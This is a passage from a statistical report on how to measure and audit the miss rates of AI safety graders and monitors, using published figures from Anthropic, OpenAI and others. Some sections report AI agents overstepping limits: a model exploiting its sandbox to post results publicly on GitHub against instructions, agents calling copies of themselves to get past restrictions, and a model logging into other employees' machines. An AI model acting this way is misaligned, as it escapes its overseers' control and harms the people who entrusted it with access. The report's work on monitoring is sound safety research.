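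| Known failures, all flagged | Zero-miss bound | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 24% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.64% | 0.75% |

The optimistic developer's upper bound on the miss rate is 2.7% after the grader catches ten failures, but the same prior gives 3.0% with no test. After 299 caught failures, the bound from the optimistic prior is much closer to the bound from the uniform prior. The Jeffreys bound stays about a third below the uniform bound however many failures the grader catches, even though statisticians call both priors "noninformative".

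Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, and that people should base the prior on what they already know. Both noninformative priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a serious drug reaction. For the new contrast agent, they instead use a prior with a mean risk of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit, even though the prior has only as much weight as data from 28 patients.

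That prior rests on long experience with a similar drug. A developer testing a new grader on a new kind of failure may have no comparable record, and benefits from a low estimate of the miss rate. An outside reviewer should therefore also ask for the zero-miss bound, and for the prior's upper limit before the test, to see how much the test data changed it.

Winkler and colleagues make a stronger case against using upper bounds in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disease look less likely. The average is also the right figure for estimating expected misses.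 If a grader catches all 299 known failures, a uniform prior gives an average miss rate of 0.33%, so the developer should expect it to miss about 0.3 out of 100 failures, while the upper bound would suggest 1.

### Separate bounds for each kind of failure

A single bound on the miss rate for all failures can hide poor detection of one kind, as Bishop's groups of cracks did. Suppose 270 of 299 known failures are requests for help with cyberattacks and 29 are for help with biological weapons, and the grader flags them all. The bound is 1% for all failures combined and 1.1% for cyberattacks, but 9.8% for biological weapons.

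The combined result would be consistent with a grader that never misses a cyberattack but misses 10% of weapons requests, since its average miss rate on this mix would be 0.97%. If weapons requests made up half of the failures in real use, that grader would miss 5% overall. And if weapons requests are far more harmful than cyberattacks, even the correct average is a poor measure of the expected harm.

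Practitioners already test graders one failure type at a time, though with small samples. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) advises developers of AI products to label 100 to 200 examples of each type and to keep 30 to 50 failures for the final test. If the grader catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5% with 30 failures and 5.8% with 50. That may be enough for a failure such as a chatbot using the wrong tone, but not for one where a single miss is serious.

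Showing with 95% confidence that a grader's miss rate is below 1% requires 299 known failures for each failure type, or 2,990 for ten types. With ten separate 95% bounds, there is also up to a 40% chance that at least one is below the true miss rate, if the tests are independent. GS and colleagues handle the same problem with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of bounds. For ten types, each bound then needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the requirement to 528 failures per type, or 5,280 in all.

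These bounds also give a poor estimate of the total miss rate. If the grader catches all 2,990 failures in the ten tests, averaging the separate bounds gives 1%, while pooling the tests gives 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same objection to the rule of three, that its pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. The pooled figure is the better estimate of the total if the ten types are equally common in real use. It can't replace the separate bounds, because a grader that missed 1% of one type and nothing else would also have a total miss rate of 0.1%. Neither figure applies to a type with no known failures, and the grader could be missing every failure of that type.

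## How often do graders in use miss serious failures?

Companies have published miss rates for several graders they run on real products or their own AI agents. Few of these rates come from tests with close to 299 known failures, the number needed to show a miss rate below 1%, and some rely on labels from another grader.

### Blocking a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that lets it act without asking the user to approve every step. Instead, a grader checks the actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A fast filter runs first, and a second stage reasons at greater length about the actions the filter flags. Anthropic published error rates on three sets of cases: 10,000 from real traffic, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an outsider.

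| | False alarms in real traffic | Missed overeager actions | Missed synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 ordinary cases, the second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40. But it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so misses rise from about 3 to 9 of the 52 overeager actions, and from 18 to 57 of the 1,000 synthetic attempts.

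Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how much harm a miss does. If 1 in 1,000 actions is overeager, 10,000 actions include ten overeager ones. The second stage lets about one more of them through than the filter alone, but raises 810 fewer false alarms. Using the filter alone would be better only if a miss did as much harm as roughly 800 needless blocks. Wiping a production database could easily do that much harm, though deleting a scratch file would not.

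The grader missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% interval of 8% to 30% for the miss rate. For the synthetic attempts, the interval is 4.3% to 7.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The overeager actions may be harder to catch because they are real, or because they are a different kind of failure. A developer who had tested only on the synthetic attempts would have published a miss rate one-third as high.

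When dangerous actions are rare, a much smaller share of a grader's flags can be correct in use than in a test. Across the same three sets, the grader flags 43 overeager actions, 943 synthetic attempts and 40 ordinary cases, so 96% of its flags are correct. If only 1 in 10,000 actions in real use is dangerous, the grader would raise about 40 false alarms and catch at most one dangerous action per 10,000 actions, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

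### When another grader supplies the labels

In Anthropic's self-assessment, Claude judges each conversation right after responding. This takes little enough computation to run very widely, because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory and the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. Zhang and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations on Claude Fable 5, but they used a stronger classifier's judgments as the reference.

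Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. The comparison doesn't show how many of the other 200 it flags, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% (if it flags none of them) to 82% (if it flags them all). The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, under the same assumption that the stronger classifier raises no false alarms.

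| Share of harmful conversations that the stronger classifier flags | Possible sensitivity, all harmful conversations | Possible sensitivity, high-priority conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% to 79% | 89% to 94% |
| 80% | 62% to 82% | 75% to 95% |
| 50% | 39% to 89% | 47% to 97% |

If the two graders tend to overlook the same conversations, the true value is near the lower end of each range. A larger sample would not narrow the ranges. Narrowing them would require finding harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

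Some such conversations probably exist. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. That is a good reason to add it as another layer, but it also means that the existing layers had been missing this misuse. Discoveries of this kind do not raise the 78%, because the comparison counts a false alarm when self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the reference classifier passed.

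Synthetic test cases avoid this problem because whoever writes them knows which ones are harmful. Anthropic tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on synthetic exchanges, and it flagged almost 95% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. If the test had 100 harmful exchanges and the classifier missed five, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be 1.6% to 11%. With 50 misses in 1,000 harmful exchanges, it would be 3.7% to 6.5%. Both intervals exclude a miss rate below 1% on exchanges like these.

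The perfect record on harmless exchanges also leaves room for false positives. Zero false alarms in 200 exchanges, for instance, would leave an upper bound of 1.5% on the false-positive rate, which is high for a kind of conversation that Anthropic describes as rare.

### Checking graders against human reviewers

Mohl and colleagues had people label the transcripts. Their graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks for AI agents: answers the agent could access, broken tools, tasks an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. The team developed the prompts on one set of transcripts, 770 of which people reviewed, then froze the prompts and tested them on a separate set.

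Graders in the test missed between 7% and 83% of flaws, depending on the flaw and the model.

Part of this spread comes from small samples, since the smallest category had only 10 confirmed flaws. A grader that catches 60% of some type of flaw on average will score between 30% and 90% on a ten-case test about 98% of the time. But chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 17% to 93%.

The flaws also leave different amounts of evidence. A broken tool usually produces an error message in the transcript. Detecting that a task is easy to guess requires working out what an agent could have done, which the transcript may not show. Failures in some of the four categories are therefore probably harder to detect than failures in others.

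Development was also harder for some flaws. The first transcripts contained few clear flaws, so Mohl and colleagues deliberately broke some tasks to create examples. They used none of these artificial flaws in the test. Three of the five benchmarks in the test were new to the graders, and results varied by benchmark. They did not try to get the best possible performance out of the models, so better prompts might raise the lowest figures considerably.

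The reference labels are also imperfect, because reviewers could see the graders' reports when they labelled the test transcripts. The reports helped them find flaws that were difficult or impossible to find unaided, but also made them more likely to find a flaw if a grader had flagged it. Imagine 100 flaws, of which a grader flags 50. Reviewers confirm all 50 but find only 40 of the other 50, matching the 80% human sensitivity that Mohl and colleagues assume in their planning. The grader's measured sensitivity is then 50 out of 90, or 56%, although it caught only 50% of the flaws.

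Even so, the graders found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading at random would probably have missed. A grader with a sensitivity of 50% is useful for finding flaws in a benchmark, because one confirmed example is enough to start a repair, but it is much less useful for showing that a benchmark has no flaws.

### Catches that led nowhere

Sometimes a grader notices a failure and nothing happens. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders by chat, using tests designed around the menu and customers of a Singapore coffee brand. The researchers generated random conversations of five to nine user turns, and an analyst read them in full, including the agent's tool use.

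A grader scored each conversation as a pass or fail on three criteria: whether the agent followed the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate determined whether the agent passed.

In a first batch, human review found nine problems that recurred across conversations. The automated system caught two of them, a miss rate of 78% (95% interval 40% to 97%). In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate flagged none of the conversations, a miss rate of 100% (95% interval 85% to 100%).

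The researchers attribute both results to the gate, but the gate seems to have caught nothing in either batch. By their numbering, the 100 conversations include the whole first batch, and the gate flagged none of the 100. The two catches must therefore have come from another part of the system, most likely the log that stores cases with a failing score.

The cause was that the gate never used the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In one set, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and all 125 passed the gate. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had not responded. Another 144 had a response and a note about its quality, and they all passed.

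The scoring criteria were a second obstacle. The grader had no criterion for 15 of the 30 recurring problems that human review confirmed, including problems with keeping track of the cart, asking for confirmation before placing an order, and allergies. In one test conversation, a customer with items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader filed this problem, one of the few in the study that could injure someone, under brand voice. Of 114 notes about the cart or the confirmation step, 113 also came with a score for brand voice.

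The grader did better with faults that appear in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than with faults that require comparing several turns. New criteria and a working connection to the gate would therefore help, but they might not be enough. A gate that treated every note as a failure would reject 57% of the 220 conversations. The researchers sorted the notes by keyword, which doesn't show how many were correct.

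The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more dangerous case of the same kind. A setting meant only for internal use at Anthropic stopped the filters from blocking messages about biological weapons. It also switched off logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer, however sensitive the filters were.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 1 for every 110,000 chats, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 of the others and a random 30 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Because the review confirmed no failures, it cannot be used to calculate the share of failures that Claude Sonnet 5 would have caught.

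### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. The grader read everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The grader caught agents calling other copies of themselves to get past restrictions, and agents trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

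The grader also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. These reports are a useful source of known failures because they don't depend on the grader. If there had been ten reports, flagging all of them would put an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. With 100, the bound would be 3.0%. But employees report what they notice, so either bound would apply only to misbehaviour visible to the person using the agent.

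The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1% of the total, came mostly from custom or local set-ups. If agents misbehave more often in unusual set-ups, that traffic could contain much more than 0.1% of the failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later test with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built a grader that reads the whole run as it develops and can stop the run.

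To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity, but it gives no counts. If the replays had included 20 severe actions and the safeguards had caught them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for severe actions would be 14%.

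The result also depends on what "low severity" means. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. In another, the model logged into other machines belonging to its user and tried to get into those of other employees, for no good reason. These actions did little harm, but someone who graded them by the harm they could have done might rate them as more severe.

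Replays are also an imperfect test because, as OpenAI notes, the model doesn't always repeat its original action. Some replays may therefore have contained nothing severe to catch. OpenAI then restored access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. That is encouraging, but the report includes only what OpenAI observed.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, the layers of monitoring the company had by October: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If each automated layer sees only what the one before it passes on, their misses add up. If each of the four layers passed on 95% of the true failures it received, 81% of all true failures would reach people. At 99% per layer, 96% would reach them.

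OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The tests can show what share of those particular cases the graders catch, but not the miss rate for open-ended traffic, because nobody knows how many failures that traffic contains. An audit can estimate that number only if it also covers activity the graders passed.

### The published miss rates compared

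The next table collects these results, along with Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts and Rohlfs and colleagues' test of MagicSchool's graders. The intervals are two-sided and exact, except the one from Mohl and colleagues, who used a normal approximation.

| Grader | Failures in the test | Reference labels | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Overeager actions | Real cases | 9 of 52 (17%) | 8% to 30% |
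| Claude Code auto mode | Attempts to send data out | Synthetic cases | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) | 4.3% to 7.3% |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Harmful exchanges | Synthetic cases | About 5% | 1.6% to 11% if there were 100 cases |
| Self-assessment | Potentially harmful conversations | A stronger classifier | 22% | None for true failures |
| Self-assessment | High-priority conversations | A stronger classifier | 6% | None for true failures |
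| Graders for benchmark flaws | Four kinds of flaw, 10 to 62 cases each | People who saw the graders' output | 7% to 83% | 0% to 58% for one grader with 10 cases |
| Ordering agent's automated checks | Recurring problems | Human review | 7 of 9 (78%) | 40% to 97% |
| Ordering agent's gate | Separate defects | Human review | 23 of 23 (100%) | 85% to 100% |
| OpenAI's safeguards for long runs | Misaligned actions in replays | OpenAI's judgement | Only low-severity actions | None without counts |
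| Claude Sonnet 5 on contractor chats | Misuse for biological weapons | Staff review of flags | No confirmed failures to test on | 0% to 100% |
| Anthropic's transcript search | Serious unauthorised internet access | Incidents already known | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| MagicSchool's graders | Flagrant failures | Synthetic cases | 0 of 570 | 0% to 0.6% |

Only the last row shows a miss rate below a few percent, but its flagrant failures were spread across 21 graders, or about 27 each. If a single grader caught all 27, the interval for its miss rate would still run from 0% to 13%.

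The intervals for auto mode and the ordering agent are already entirely above 4%, so a larger test would most likely confirm that these graders miss more than a few percent of such failures. Their developers need a better grader, a lower threshold or, for the ordering agent, a gate that uses the scores.

Anthropic has only four known incidents with which to test the transcript search. It would need 59, all found by the search, to show with 95% confidence that the search misses fewer than 5% of such incidents.

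Most of the other failures in the table are not severe enough for one undetected case to matter. A lost coffee order is a nuisance, and a flawed benchmark gives a misleading score. The four internet incidents are the only group made up entirely of real failures that a developer had confirmed as serious.

Among the miss rates in the table that are based on counted misses, the lowest is 5.7%, for synthetic attempts to send data out. A developer who expects 100 severe failures would need a miss rate of about 0.1% to have a 90% chance of missing none, and 5.7% is more than 50 times that rate.

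## Why might a measured miss rate not hold for the failures that matter?

If a grader flags all 2,995 known failures in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of failures like those. Severe failures in real use may be subtler than the known ones, or of a kind nobody thought to test. Experts may also have overlooked some failures when labelling, and the grader or the model it screens may have changed since the test. For any of these reasons, the bound can be far too low in use even if it is correct for the test set, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't help.

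### Obvious and subtle failures

Suppose a grader flags 99% of obvious failures and 60% of subtle ones. If w is the share of failures that are subtle:

sensitivity = (1 − w) × 99% + w × 60%

| Share of failures that are subtle | Sensitivity | Expected misses among 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 10% | 95% | 5 |
| 50% | 80% | about 20 |
| 100% | 60% | 40 |

A developer who tests this grader on 1,000 failures, a tenth of them subtle, can expect 49 misses and an upper bound of 6.2% on the miss rate. If half of the failures in real use are subtle, the true miss rate is 20.5%, more than three times the bound. With 10,000 known failures in the same proportions, the bound would fall to 5.3%, further below the true rate.

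Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if its range of patients is too narrow. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the cut-off. In a hypothetical example, two studies evaluate the same test for bacterial infection. One compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97%, which means the test missed 3 of every 100 infections. The other tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72%, or 28 missed infections in every 100.

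Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, separate this effect from the quality of the test. They consider a tongue swab that detects tuberculosis only when the airways contain enough bacteria. By their estimates, it would detect 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for symptoms. The swab needs the same amount of bacteria in all three groups, but people who feel ill tend to have more. Kendall and colleagues therefore regard the detection threshold, rather than any one sensitivity, as the test's true characteristic. A grader's item detection limit has the same advantage of not depending on which group is tested, provided that developers can rank failures by how visible they are.

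Known AI failures are often found because someone noticed a problem, as with patients who seek care. For example, a user complained or an employee saw an agent do something odd. Failures that nobody noticed are probably subtler on average.

The mix of blatant and borderline failures can also shift as a model improves. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease becoming rarer because everyone's underlying values moved away from the cut-off that defines it. More of the remaining cases were then borderline, and the test's sensitivity fell. If safety training removes a model's blatant failures first, an unchanged grader could likewise miss a larger share of those that remain.

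### Invented test failures

Developers can rarely find enough natural failures to bound the miss rate tightly, but a language model can quickly invent hundreds. The resulting bound applies only to failures like the invented ones.

Suppose that a share u of real failures is unlike anything in the test, and that the grader might miss all of them. If b is the upper bound for the kinds of failure tested:

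upper bound on the overall miss rate = (1 − u) × b + u

| Share of real failures unlike the test | Bound after 299 catches out of 299 | Bound after 2,995 out of 2,995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The overall bound can't be lower than u, and testing more invented failures provides no information about u.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both test the monitoring of their internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI recommends making these resemble real attacks, because otherwise the catch rates aren't informative. It also notes that Anthropic reports how often its graders flag the attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts get past later filters and reach a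 person. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a grader's measured miss rate can differ greatly depending on how evaluators produce the test failures.

Even the choice of which test examples to keep can change a measured miss rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors to estimate how much text on the web is AI-written, and measured their miss rates on existing collections of labelled AI text. Dropping some rows from the English test data raised one detector's measured miss rate from 10% to 27%. Keeping those rows would have made the estimated amount of AI text about 20% too low.

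Misses on invented failures are more informative than catches, because a single miss on a realistic failure proves that the grader has a weakness, while even many catches can't rule out weaknesses elsewhere.

Natural failures are realistic by definition, but people have to recognise them before using them to test a grader. When AISI built a grader to find AI models cheating in its evaluations, it estimated the miss rate from examples of cheating that people had identified. It still described its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the grader may have missed some. People may have missed some too, and the estimated miss rate would not account for those cases.

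### Errors in the reference labels

If experts overlook a failure, the measured miss rate doesn't count it, even if the grader missed it too. Suppose that 1,000 outputs are severe failures, and a grader flags 950 and misses 50. Experts recognise 900 of the failures and label the other 100 acceptable. The true miss rate is 5%, but the measured rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the experts overlooked all 50 failures that the grader missed, to about 5.6%, if they overlooked none of those 50.

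| Failures overlooked by both | Misses among the 900 known failures | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 5 (the average if their errors are independent) | 45 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the grader catches all 900 known failures. The upper bound on its miss rate is therefore 0.33%, one-fifteenth of the true rate. The developer has no reason to doubt this bound, because the grader and the experts agree on every known failure.

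Doctors have this problem with typhoid, because the usual reference test, a blood culture, detects only about half of cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new test that detects 80% of cases. If the new test and the culture err independently, comparing them gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. But if their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of every 50 cases that the culture detects, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%.

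AI graders and human experts also struggle with some of the same outputs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models with prompts designed to get around their safety training, reports that responses to these prompts are harder for both automated graders and trained annotators to assess, especially when the responses are encoded or written as stories.

Experts can also label acceptable outputs as failures. If 3 of 299 labeled failures are actually acceptable and a perfect grader passes them, it appears to have missed three, and the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1.0% to 2.6%. This mistake is easier to correct than a failure the experts overlooked, because the developer can reread the three apparent misses but has no reason to reread an output that both the experts and the grader passed. Rechecking only the apparent misses can lower the measured miss rate but not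 raise it, even if the original figure was already too low.

### Shared blind spots

A developer may add a second grader to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 5% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.25% of failures.

Misses that tend to coincide make this figure too low. For each failure, let A be 1 if the first grader misses it and 0 if not, and define B the same way for the second grader. If both graders have a miss rate of m, A and B each have a variance of m × (1 − m), and their covariance is the joint miss rate minus m². The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives:

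joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The table uses a miss rate of 5% for each grader. Its last column assumes that a developer expects 100 failures and that the failures are independent.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of the first grader's misses that the second also misses | Chance that both miss at least one of the expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.49% | 10% | 39% |
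| 0.21 | 1.2% | 25% | 71% |
| 0.56 | 2.9% | 58% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 99% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between two graders' misses can nearly double their joint miss rate. The increase is proportionally larger for better graders. If two graders each miss 1% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.21, both miss the same failure 0.22% of the time, which is 22 times the rate if their misses were independent.

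*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between graders' errors when language models chose the better of two responses and their choices were compared with reference labels. Ten graders, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average pairwise error correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

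These errors are wrong choices between two responses, so misses of severe failures could be more or less correlated. Wrong reference labels can also inflate the measured correlation, because two graders that are both right then count as making the same error. Suppose two graders each err on 4% of comparisons, independently, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each grader would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the ten small graders, but those graders were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference.

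Other evidence also points to shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors correlate more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different type of model sold for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The study tested only two models of Jev's type, but it suggests that switching to another kind of grader may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

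Graders with nothing in common can still miss the same failures, because some failures are harder to detect. For example, two graders might each flag 99% of obvious failures and 60% of subtle ones, with independent misses within each group. If a tenth of failures are subtle, 1.6% of all failures get past both graders, compared with 0.24% if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.29. Kendall and colleagues report a similar pattern in tuberculosis. A blood test for inflammation, which doesn't measure the bacteria themselves, detected 91% of patients with many bacteria in their sputum and 47% of those with few.

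A weaker grader can be a useful second check if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small one. Suppose the first grader misses 5% of failures. If the second grader is equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both will miss 2.2% of failures. If the second grader misses 34% but the correlation is only 0.07, both will miss 2.4%. The weaker grader may also raise many more false alarms.

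Shared misses do less harm in a cascade, where a failure reaches a reviewer only if every stage flags it. If two stages each flag 95% of failures, about 90% reach a reviewer when the stages' misses are independent, and 95% when both stages miss the same failures.

### Changes after the test

A developer may change how a grader reads its material, for example by splitting long documents among several copies of a model. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested how splitting documents affects the detection of contradictions, using 16 planted in four long documents. In one, a contract capped liability in one section and removed the cap in another. When a single copy read the whole document, nine of the ten models tested missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions. When five copies each reviewed different sections and the system merged their reviews into one report, the same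 nine missed 74% to 100%.

The copies' instructions named sections that didn't match the documents, so Fukui corrected the instructions and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 on two documents. Splitting the documents still raised the miss rate from 12.5% to 85%. A large rise is unsurprising because no copy read both of the sections that contradicted each other. The test included only contradictions of this kind, and splitting may help with other failures. For instance, a grader might find a single dangerous command more easily in a short piece of a transcript than among all the harmless activity in a long one. Splitting could therefore lower the miss rate for one type of failure and raise it for another.

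A grader's miss rate can also change when the model it screens changes. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about politically sensitive images and subjects. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers that promoted the Chinese government's account rose. A grader that looked for refusals would have reported an improvement. The four models also differ in size, and one differs in architecture, so the study can't show what caused the shift. Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the odds of an answer that promoted the government's account, so a test set collected only in English would contain too few of these answers.

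AISI has tracked whether new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A grader may therefore miss a larger share of a new model's failures than it missed of an older model's.

An update to the grader can also raise the miss rate. The false alarms after the vendor's upgrade at MagicSchool were easy to notice, but extra misses would be harder to notice because they would barely change the number of flags.

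### What better tests cost

These problems limit what a developer can claim from a measured miss rate, but measuring it is still useful. Without the test on obvious and subtle failures, nobody would know that the grader in the first example is weak on subtle ones.

A developer who doesn't know the mix of failures can measure the miss rate for each type separately and then assume an unfavourable mix. Suppose a grader misses 3 of 299 obvious failures and 40 of 100 subtle ones. The upper bounds on the two miss rates are 2.6% and 49%, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The overall miss rate is at most 49% for any mix of the two types, or at most 12% if no more than a fifth of real failures are subtle. This approach requires enough known failures of each type, and it leaves out types that nobody has tested. The worst-case figure may also be too high to be useful, and the 12%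 figure requires evidence that no more than a fifth of real failures are subtle.

Fresh natural failures can provide some of that evidence, but the ones people find may not be typical. If half of all failures are subtle, and people notice 80% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones, then only a fifth of the failures they find will be subtle. Natural failures are also scarce, though even a few can cast serious doubt on a claimed miss rate. If a grader misses two of ten fresh failures, a claimed miss rate of 1% is hard to believe, because the chance of two or more misses at that rate is only 0.4%. Catching all ten would be much weaker evidence in the grader's favour, because the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still be 26%.

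Several experts can reduce errors in the reference labels by labeling outputs separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts. This takes more expert time, and the experts may still share a blind spot. Combining different reference tests doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the typhoid example, Storey and colleagues also tried a reference that required a fever and a positive result on either the blood culture or a second test. With the same correlation of 0.4 between the new test and the culture, the new test's sensitivity appeared to be 53% instead of 80%.

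Statistical corrections need information that developers often lack. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two correction methods, both of which require the reference standard's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Latent class models instead estimate the accuracy of several tests together, without treating any of them as the truth. But *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that these models give biased results if they assume independent errors when the errors are correlated.

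A developer using two graders together can avoid estimating the correlation between their misses by running both on the same known failures and counting the ones that both miss. This takes many more known failures than assuming independence would. If the developer could assume independence, 59 known failures, all flagged by both graders, would bound each miss rate at 5%, and multiplying the two bounds would give a joint rate of 0.25%. Showing directly that the joint rate is below 0.25% takes 1,197 known failures, with none missed by both.

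When the grader, its prompt or the workflow changes, the developer can rerun the old test with little effort because the labels already exist, and read any failure that the old version caught and the new one misses. Developers may gradually tune the grader to those particular failures, so they need to keep some in reserve. If the screened model changes, the developer also has to collect new failures, because the known ones came from the old model, and a safer model will produce them more slowly.

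## How can missed failures be found without labelling everything?

To find the five failures the grader misses in the running example, a developer has to look at some of the almost 10 million outputs it passed, or find evidence that doesn't depend on this grader.

### Labelling a random sample of passed outputs

The simplest audit is to have experts label a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed. Lawyers do this when software sorts documents for a court case. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic document review, describes a check called an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the elusion rate, which for a grader is:

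elusion rate = misses / all outputs passed

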